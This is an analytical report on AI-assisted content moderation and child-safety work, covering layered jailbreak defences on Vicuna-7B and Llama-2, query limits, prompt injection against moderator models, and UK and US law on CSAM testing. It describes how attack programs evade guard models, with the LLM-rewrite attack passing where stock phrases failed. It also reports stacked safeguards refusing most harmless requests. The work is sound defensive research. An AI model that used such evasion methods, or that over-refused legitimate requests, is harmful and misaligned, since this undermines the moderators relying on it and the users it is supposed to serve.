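The term *p*² is the joint miss rate for independent filters, and the rest is the extra share that gets through because their misses are correlated. With *p* = 0.1, one filter misses 10,000 of 100,000 abusive messages. A second filter reduces this to 1,000 if the misses are independent (*r* = 0) and to 5,500 if *r* = 0.5. It makes no difference if *r* = 1, because both filters miss exactly the same messages.

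False positives also add up if either filter can block a message. Two filters that each wrongly block 1% of harmless messages will together block about 2% of them if their errors are independent, but only 1% if they always make the same errors. A second filter that differs from the first in both the abuse it misses and the harmless messages it blocks therefore catches more abuse but also blocks more harmless messages. The earlier calculation for a second check assumed that both detectors had to flag a message, a rule that blocks fewer harmless messages but lets more abuse through.

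### A seven-layer defence

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how well such layers work together. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a chatbot model from 2023. They chose it because it is weakly protected and attacks on it succeed often enough to compare defences. The safeguards were meant to stop people from getting harmful answers out of a chatbot, which is a different task from moderating posts.

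The strongest safeguard was a guard model that checked both requests and answers. The others were:

- the gibberish filter
- a check for odd characters
- two probes, small classifiers that read the chatbot's internal activity at an early and a middle stage
- a standing instruction that encouraged the chatbot to refuse
- a voting system, in which the chatbot answers four slightly altered copies of each request and the majority decides whether it refuses

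An attack program that knew which defence it faced made three separate attempts at each of 100 harmful requests. The researchers also sent 100 similar but harmless requests.

| Defence | Attack success | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model | 3% | 26% |
| Voting system | 65% | 20% |
| Gibberish filter | 72% | 8% |
| Odd-character check | 74% | 8% |
| Early probe | 75% | 15% |
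| Middle probe | 73% | 26% |
| Instruction to refuse | 75% | 39% |
| All except the guard model | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

The guard model cut attack success from 74% to 3%. The voting system helped a little, and the other five safeguards made no measurable difference on their own. Adding all six to the guard model lowered attack success from 3% to 2%, which could be chance, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 26% to 83%. An LLM graded most of the answers, and a human check suggested that it missed some successful attacks, but such errors can't explain the guard model's effect.

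Testing the safeguards only separately would have missed some of the harmless requests that they refuse together. When they ran one at a time, 60 of the 100 harmless requests were refused by at least one of them. When they ran together, they refused those 60 and another 23, probably because the instruction and the voting system both change what the chatbot receives and so can interact. The seven safeguards together also refused 398 of 400 harmless requests from another collection. Another drawback of the voting system is that the chatbot has to write four answers instead of one.

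The settings did not carry over to new material either. The researchers had set the middle probe to block 1% of ordinary instructions, but it blocked 26% of the harmless requests in the main test. Those requests cover subjects close to the harmful ones, as many posts by victims and counsellors do.

Testing the safeguards separately also made their combined protection look better than it was. Without the guard model, the six remaining safeguards together let through 57% of attacks, compared with the 47% predicted from the requests that had beaten every safeguard individually. None of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member alone. Multiplying the rates at which attacks got past each of the six, as if the safeguards were independent, would predict that only 14% get through. But many attacks failed because the chatbot itself refused to help, and multiplying counts those refusals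 six times.

The results don't establish that the safeguards share a blind spot, which the researchers had expected because they all work on the same chatbot. Correlations between pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard model, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, but two runs of the same attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62. Much of the overlap arises because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever the defence. The two probes, the gibberish filter and the odd-character check also rarely intervened, each letting through at least 770 of the 800 attack prompts the researchers collected.

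The guard model's success depended on the attack. A second attack program used an LLM to read the chatbot's replies and rewrite the request. It tried about 24 versions of each request, compared with about 720 for the first program. It succeeded 19% of the time against the guard model and 22% of the time with no defence, so the guard model made little or no difference. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the guard model recognised the first program's stock phrases as an attempted jailbreak, while the second program's requests looked innocent.

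On Llama-2, a better protected chatbot from the same year, all seven safeguards together stopped all 300 attempts but also refused all 500 harmless requests. Much of this over-refusal came from Llama-2 itself, which without added safeguards had already refused half of one collection of harmless requests and 88% of the other. Newer models may do better, but a platform would still need to test attacks on its whole system and count the harmless material it blocks.

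### Limiting queries

Limiting how often an account can post slows trial and error. It would stop the word-swapping attacks on hate-speech detectors, which needed more than 200 queries per text. It would do much less against the attack by Yang and colleagues, whose formatted messages usually passed within three attempts. The attacks on the guard model show the same problem, because the program that made far fewer attempts did better.

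Suppose each new version of an abusive message has a 5% chance of getting through, independently of the others. Someone who can try 24 versions has a 71% chance of at least one success. A limit of three tries per account reduces this to 14%, but using ten accounts raises it to 79%. How well the limit works therefore depends on how well the platform recognises accounts that belong to the same person. The limit also can't stop someone from practising on a guard model that anyone can download.

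A platform can limit what attackers learn from each attempt to evade its detector by hiding the detector's score or waiting before it announces a decision. Hiding the score has little downside for users, but waiting does harm if the post stays visible in the meantime.

Limits can also hurt the people they are supposed to protect. Restricting the number of reports per account would slow a hostile crowd, but it would obstruct a woman who has received 300 abusive messages in one night and wants to report them all. None of these trials measured how many honest users a limit would affect.

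### Separating policy from content

Developers can guard against prompt injection by putting the policy in a higher-priority message than the user's post and marking where the post begins and ends. This adds little overhead because the platform still sends the model only one request.

However, there is little evidence that this separation protects moderation decisions. The gpt-oss-safeguard models often failed OpenAI's test of whether they prioritize higher-ranking instructions. In another test, telling a model to ignore instructions inside a reviewer's false comment recovered little accuracy. Ranking and warnings are therefore unreliable safeguards, though neither test measured how much worse the models would have done without any separation.

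A direct trial would run a model on the same hostile posts with and without separation and count the verdicts that changed. It should also include harmless posts that contain instructions, such as a teacher's message telling pupils what to write, because a model that has learned to treat instructions as suspicious might flag them.

A fixed classifier keeps the platform's rules more strictly separate from the posts than a moderator model does, because it receives no written policy that a post could override. It returns only a score. Attackers can still swap words to lower that score, and the platform can no longer change its rules by editing a written policy. The platform could run both systems, since they have different weaknesses, but they might still miss some of the same posts, so the platform would have to measure how correlated their misses are.

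### Judging whole conversations

Kaushik and colleagues advise Roblox to assess conversations instead of single lines, which could reveal grooming that builds up slowly. But in their audit, the best LLM they tried missed more than a quarter of the unsafe conversations, and most of the conversations it flagged were harmless. They didn't also test the model on the same chats line by line, so the audit doesn't show how much the context helped.

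Using context also takes more computing. If a model rereads the conversation after every new message, it reads 1 + 2 + ... + 50 = 1,275 messages in a 50-message chat instead of 50. Checking after every tenth message reduces this to 150, but a child may then receive nine more messages before the next check. Storing what the model has already computed can avoid some of this work.

Longer extracts may also make some attacks easier. Harmless text around the abuse already helps single posts get past detectors, and hundreds of friendly messages could do the same in a conversation. A groomer who waits several weeks or moves the child to another app may leave the earlier evidence outside the extract. The platform could keep private chats for longer to prevent this, but a leak would then expose more of what children have written.

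### Giving the model no power to act alone

Whether or not separation works, a platform can limit what the model is allowed to do, as David C advises. This reduces the harm a successful attack can cause, though it doesn't lower the attack success rate. A platform could let the model label and sort posts, use separate software to stop the model from closing accounts, and leave bans and police reports to people. With these limits, Discord's software could not have closed accounts automatically over the popcorn picture.

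Having people check every flag takes staff time and delays decisions, and a large platform may need thousands of reviewers to do it. Many platforms will therefore want the model to handle some cases alone. Letting it dismiss reports is open to abuse, even though this may seem the safest power to give it, because people who post abuse benefit from wrongful dismissals just as malicious reporters benefit from wrongful bans.

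Such mistakes are hard to find with spot checks. In Google's pilot, about 13 of the roughly 1,120 reports that the model could have dismissed were real violations. If staff rechecked a random 5% of them, they would read 56 reports and probably find one violation or none, too few for them to notice that somebody was manipulating the model. With 100 times as many reports, a 5% sample would contain about 65 violations, but staff would have to read 5,600 reports to find them.

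A platform can also restrict the model to actions that are easy to undo, such as hiding a post until a person reviews it. This limits the damage from mistakes, but malicious reporters can still try to get posts hidden. If they get a woman's request for help hidden for two days, the platform can restore it, but people who could have helped her may see it too late.

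## Practitioners' accounts and rules for sensitive deployments

How much a platform or charity can safely leave to a model depends on its staff, its users and the law as well as test results. Content moderators, hotline staff and investigators know things about this work that laboratory trials don't measure.

### Five workshops with experts

*How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with 43 experts from 15 countries. The team, mostly Google researchers, held five six-hour workshops between March 2024 and January 2025, each on a different field of online harm. Participants described their experiences with generative AI, heard a 45-minute introduction to it and wrote down the changes they expected in the next year or two. They then discussed how attackers might use it and finished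 by writing a story, set two years ahead, in which it reduced harm in their field.

Practitioners wanted AI to handle the obvious cases so that people could spend their time on difficult ones and child-safety staff would see less of the worst material. Hate speech experts hoped it could judge posts in languages for which platforms have few moderators. Investigators could use it to group photographs of the same child or to trace the accounts and payments behind a scam. One participant imagined a "comforting mommybot" that would read a harassed person's messages for her and guide her through several platforms' reporting procedures.

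The experts' fears were often about the organisations that would use the technology. A child-safety expert said that workloads were sometimes growing by a couple of hundred per cent a year while resources stagnated. An expert on hate speech worried that managers would see cheap software removing the blatant abuse while expensive moderators spent their time on ambiguous texts, such as one that might be only a poem, and would dismiss the moderators. Another pointed out that easy cases help train new moderators and help a team agree on its rules. A platform that gives people only the hard cases would lose these benefits, and accuracy tests would not measure that loss.

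Safeguards on AI models can also obstruct people working to prevent abuse. Kelley and colleagues note that a model designed to avoid every topic involving children blocks child-protection staff as well as offenders. Those staff may then turn to less secure models they can download and adapt.

The five fields differ in what the experts expect:

| Field | Effect on attackers | Use in defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
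| Child safety | Offenders can make endless new images that no hash list contains | Finding new material and sorting reports, but only if the whole system changes |
| Election integrity | A modest effect, because false claims were already plentiful | Little hope for full automation, some for records of where media came from |
| Hate and harassment | More people can attack, and more people become targets | Possibly a transformation, once models can judge coded and borderline posts |
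| Scams | More scammers, with more convincing messages | Better detection and investigation, which may keep the two sides roughly balanced |
| Violent extremism | Help with most steps, from propaganda to planning attacks | Counter-messages and disruption, which raise privacy and human rights questions |

Some of the stories show how easily protective work could become surveillance. In one, a platform detects that an activist is moving towards violence, and an avatar of the singer Taylor Swift talks her out of an attack. A system that could detect this would also have to monitor many people who never plan anything violent.

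### What small samples can show

The workshops show which problems experienced people worry about and how they think those problems arise, but not how common each view is. Kelley and colleagues invited participants personally, met them in Google's offices and paid them. They also asked for optimistic stories, so it is unsurprising that participants from every field saw benefits. One story, in which the platforms solve online toxicity, may not have been meant seriously. The researchers accept that the format may have influenced what people said, though they think the open discussions counterbalanced this. The last workshop took place in January 2025, so the experts were judging much weaker models than today's.

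A single credible account can still establish that something happens. One expert on extremism described landscape images that reproduce fragments of terrorist propaganda. Followers recognise the pattern, but large platforms' moderation systems miss it. This suggests that extremists already use disguises that people can read but detectors can't, like the formatted text tested in the laboratory.

In interviews for a 2026 article in *AI & Society*, seven UK law enforcement practitioners pointed to a "testing gap". Safety tests often send a model a single prompt, whereas offenders work in several steps and combine several tools. An offender who has downloaded a model can train it further to remove the refusals it showed in the test, and the test doesn't cover the offender's other tools. Many tests of detectors have a similar gap because they give the detector one text at a time, while Roblox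 users split a forbidden request over several lines.

Seven people are enough to identify such a gap but not to list all the methods offenders use. If one practitioner in ten had seen a certain method, a random sample of seven would have a 48% chance of including nobody who had seen it. A method that no interviewee mentions may therefore be fairly common.

### Why realistic testing can be illegal

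To close the gap, testers would have to try the whole sequence of steps. This is legally difficult for CSAM, because if a red team prompts an image generator for CSAM and the model produces it, the team has made an illegal image.

Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examine this problem from a mainly American point of view. They work at Carnegie Mellon University and at Thorn, a non-profit organisation that develops technology for detecting CSAM. They summarise who may do what:

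| | Public | AI companies | Hotlines such as NCMEC | Police |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access CSAM | No | Generally no | Yes | Yes |
| Use hashes of it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train a model on it | No | Generally no | Yes | Yes |
| Generate it | No | No | No | Yes |

AI companies know their models but generally aren't allowed to look at abuse material. Hotline staff, who know the material, aren't allowed to test whether a model can produce it. The police are allowed to do both, but Kale and colleagues say they may lack the money or the technical skill.

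The restrictions that keep developers from training CSAM detectors on real examples usually also keep them from testing on such examples without help from a hotline or the police. There is no public benchmark for comparing detectors. In certain cases, US companies may be able to extract numerical descriptions of abuse images found on their own platforms and train a detector on those.

Researchers can study harmless stand-ins instead. An image generator trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography might combine the two. Kale and colleagues tested whether a model can combine things it has only seen separately. They trained small models on faces with a certain hair colour and on faces with glasses, but never on faces with both. With 750 pictures of glasses in the training data, a model combined glasses with blonde hair in about 0.1% of its images. With 1,000 pictures, the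 share rose to 1.5%.

In a second test, with black hair, the researchers used a procedure designed to bring out the combination. After training on only 250 pictures of glasses, the model produced it more than 25% of the time. The two tests used different hair colours, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a model's ordinary output can greatly understate what a determined user could get from it, the same weakness the police described. They also suggest that developers would have to remove nearly all the risky pictures from the training data to prevent such combinations, though larger models may behave differently.

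### UK and US law on authorised tests

In the UK, creating, possessing or distributing CSAM is illegal even if AI made it, as the government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains. While Parliament was considering the Act, the government acknowledged in a paper that developers could not identify when safeguards failed or verify that a fix worked.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted for producing CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. A person has a defence if they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or were helping the regulator Ofcom with its online safety work. A tester who relied on this defence would have to prove it after being charged. The defence covers only the new offence, not the older offences concerning the images the generator produces.

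The Act therefore contains a separate "technology testing defence". According to the UK government, it allows a minister to permit relevant organisations to possess such generators for purposes such as testing their capabilities. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) explains that the government widened the defence while the Act was still a Bill, so that testers could also look for harms to adults. The defence applies throughout the UK.

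This defence protects a tester only after a minister has made regulations and authorised that tester. The Crime and Policing Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) gives 29 June as the date it would take effect, but its commencement section leaves the starting date of most provisions to later regulations. The new image-generator offence was still not in force in late August.

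The government said when it announced the plan in November 2025 that technology firms and child safety charities would be able to test models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also developed a safety protocol with Thorn to go with the new powers. In *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, the Internet Watch Foundation, which runs the UK's hotline for CSAM, welcomes the change but objects that permitting tests "is not the same as requiring them". It wants companies to test every AI system before they sell it. Under a voluntary scheme, the companies with the weakest safeguards may be the least likely to ask for a test.

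According to Kale and colleagues, the United States has no comparable arrangement. They say that intentionally generating CSAM is illegal there, citing the PROTECT Act of 2003, and that prompting a model for it breaks the law even if the purpose is to check the training data. Developers therefore test stand-ins or avoid the subject. UK authorisation would not protect a company that ran the same test in California.

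### A proposal for new tests and the objections to it

Kale and colleagues want policymakers to create a secure way for vetted institutions to test models for CSAM. In the meantime, they advise AI companies to work with hotlines and the police, and they advise researchers to develop tests that produce no finished image, for example by examining a model's internal workings. They also want developers to disclose whether they searched their training data for CSAM.

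Companies publish little about such checks. Kale and colleagues looked at the public documentation of 14 widely used image and video generators. Nine had a document describing the model and its risks, but only those for OpenAI's two Sora models reported an evaluation for CSAM. The researchers acknowledge that the other companies may have safeguards they don't describe. Outsiders can't check these, however.

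Kale and colleagues argue that child safety needs new methods, not just better use of existing ones, because existing methods rely on data and tests that the law forbids. This argument is convincing for detectors and image generators, which developers would normally test on the real material. It is less convincing for some of the 15 open problems on their list, such as making watermarks that survive editing, because researchers can do much of that work with ordinary pictures.

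Others would change the law, which could make new technical methods unnecessary. The UK's testing defence is a step in this direction, but it solves only part of the problem. Somebody may still have to look at the results, which can be traumatic. Offenders could also download a model that passed testing before release and retrain it, and Kale and colleagues say that most AI-generated abuse material comes from open-source models. Staff or intruders could leak what a testing centre holds. The researchers recognise this risk and call for strict rules on access, but leave the details to policymakers.

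Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) write in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that offenders use AI-generated CSAM to make new images of past victims and to groom, coerce and blackmail children. They are replying to a few people who doubt that it does much harm or consider it preferable to other CSAM. Portnoff co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent, but workshop participants described the same harm. One had come across a new, AI-generated set of images of a woman who had been abused as a child years before.

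The size of the problem is less certain. Kale and colleagues cite more than 440,000 AI-related reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2025. Many may have been false alarms, because about three-quarters of the AI-related reports for the whole year came from Amazon, and most of those were mistaken matches. The UK government cites a 26,385% rise in AI-generated abuse videos found by the Internet Watch Foundation, to 3,443 in 2025, which implies that the foundation had found only 13 the year before. The increase is serious, but the percentage is so high mainly because the starting number was so low.

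### Duties that platforms already have

Testing can't prevent every error or abuse after a system goes into use. Several of the duties people propose for that stage already apply to platforms in the European Union under the Digital Services Act of 2022:

- A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must normally give the user reasons and say whether it used automated means.
- Users can appeal, and the platform may not decide the appeal by automated means alone.
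- Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year.
- If someone often sends plainly unfounded reports, the platform must warn them and then stop processing their reports for a time.

However, the guarantee of human involvement applies only to the appeal, not to the original decision. A platform could still close an account automatically, as Discord did over the popcorn picture, if it explained the decision and let the user appeal. Small companies are exempt from the rules on appeals and unfounded reports.

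The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to have reporting and complaints procedures and to keep records. Since 29 June 2026, an amendment in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 has also required platforms to have systems for taking down intimate images within 48 hours if the person shown reports that somebody shared them without consent. The duty also covers copies the platform identifies. The person reporting must give contact details and declare that the report is true and made in good faith.

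A short deadline helps victims, because other people can copy an image while it stays online. It could also help people who make malicious reports. The platform is allowed to leave the image up if it considers that the image isn't intimate or that the person reporting it isn't the person shown, but it may struggle to tell from a form whether they are the same person. A cautious company will be tempted to remove the picture rather than check. The amendment adds a fast complaints procedure for people who report images, but not for people whose harmless pictures are removed.

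The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK equivalent require organisations to collect personal data for stated purposes and to keep it no longer than they need it. They also require organisations to report serious breaches of personal data to a regulator. A prompt injection that makes a model dismiss a threat might expose no data, so the organisation might not have to report it under this rule. Any duty to report incidents should also cover manipulated decisions.

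A tool deployed for one stated purpose can still serve others. The UK government says that when border officers scan travellers' devices for CSAM, the software looks only for files in a police database of known abuse material. In trials with travellers who consented, officers examined 44 devices, and 70% yielded useful intelligence. Only 33% of that intelligence was relevant to child protection. The government does not explain what the rest concerned or whether it came from the scan. Critics of client-side scanning expect governments to extend the list of targets, but here the search may have produced information for other purposes without any change to that list.

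### A charity that ranks abuse reports

Suppose a charity receives 1,000 reports of online abuse a week, and its staff can read only 300 of them on the day they arrive. About 20 come from people in immediate danger. If the staff picked reports at random, they would read about 6 of these 20 the same day. If an LLM scores every report for urgency and the staff start with the highest scores, they read 18 of the 20 urgent reports the same day.

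Data protection law covers this system, but the Digital Services Act and the Online Safety Act probably don't, because the charity doesn't publish users' posts. Most of the other duties would apply only if the charity adopted them voluntarily, and some don't suit this system.

**Human review.** The charity needs a rule that a person reads every report within, say, three days and that the model can't close any. Requiring a person to approve serious penalties would not help the two people whose reports the model ranked too low, because the model doesn't impose penalties. The danger is that a low score could leave a woman waiting for days while her former partner watches her house. Before staff pass a name to the police, one of them should also read the original report, since a model's summary can mislead them.

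**Reasons and appeal.** The charity can publish its general criteria, such as threats of violence and whether the abuser knows the victim's address. Telling each person why their report received a low score is riskier, because an abuser who reads the victim's email would learn that she had asked for help, and a malicious reporter would learn what to write next time. A staffed telephone line where people can ask for a review would be safer.

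The person accused in a report also has an interest in being heard. But if the charity warns him before it contacts a platform or the police, he may destroy evidence or attack the victim. The platform or the police therefore have to give him the chance to reply later.

The duties conflict most over how long to keep reports for audit. An auditor would want to know whether the model often misses urgent reports from a particular group, such as people who write poor English. If the charity deletes reports after four weeks, it will hold about 8 urgent reports that the model ranked too low, which is too few to tell. After a year it would have about 104, but it would also hold 52,000 accounts of abuse, many with names and addresses, and an abuser could learn from a leak where his victim lives.

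One compromise is to delete the text of each report once the case is closed but keep a record of how urgent it was judged to be. Staff could judge the urgency of each report without seeing the model's score, then record both, along with the language the report was written in. An auditor could then calculate error rates from a year of records that contain no names. But the auditor would have to trust the staff's judgements, and couldn't find a prompt injection because the hostile text would be gone. The charity could keep a small random sample of full reports for a few months, encrypted and readable only by the auditor. A leak would then do less harm than if the charity kept every report, but it would still do some, and the sample might miss an attack that used only a few reports.

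**Incident reporting.** A hostile group could send 1,000 fake emergencies in one week, and the model might score them as highly as the 18 real ones it recognises. Staff who read 300 of these reports in random order would then reach about 5 of the 18 on the day they arrived, fewer than they would have found by picking at random before the attack. Other charities need to know about such an attack quickly, and workshop participants also wanted organisations to share such warnings faster. But publishing the full text of the fake reports would give other attackers a template. The charity could instead send the text privately to other hotlines and the model's supplier, and tell the public only how many people had to wait.

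The charity might state in writing that the model's only purpose is to get help sooner to people in danger. This would rule out searching the reports for drug offences when the police ask, or letting the supplier train a commercial product on them. The rule needs an exception for threats to somebody else's life, or staff would have to break it when a report reveals a planned killing. The exception should name the person who decides when it applies and require a written record, because otherwise anyone who wants the data can call the request an emergency. Since the charity could rewrite the rule later, its trustees should have to approve any change. The auditor should check that the model's instructions match the stated purpose.
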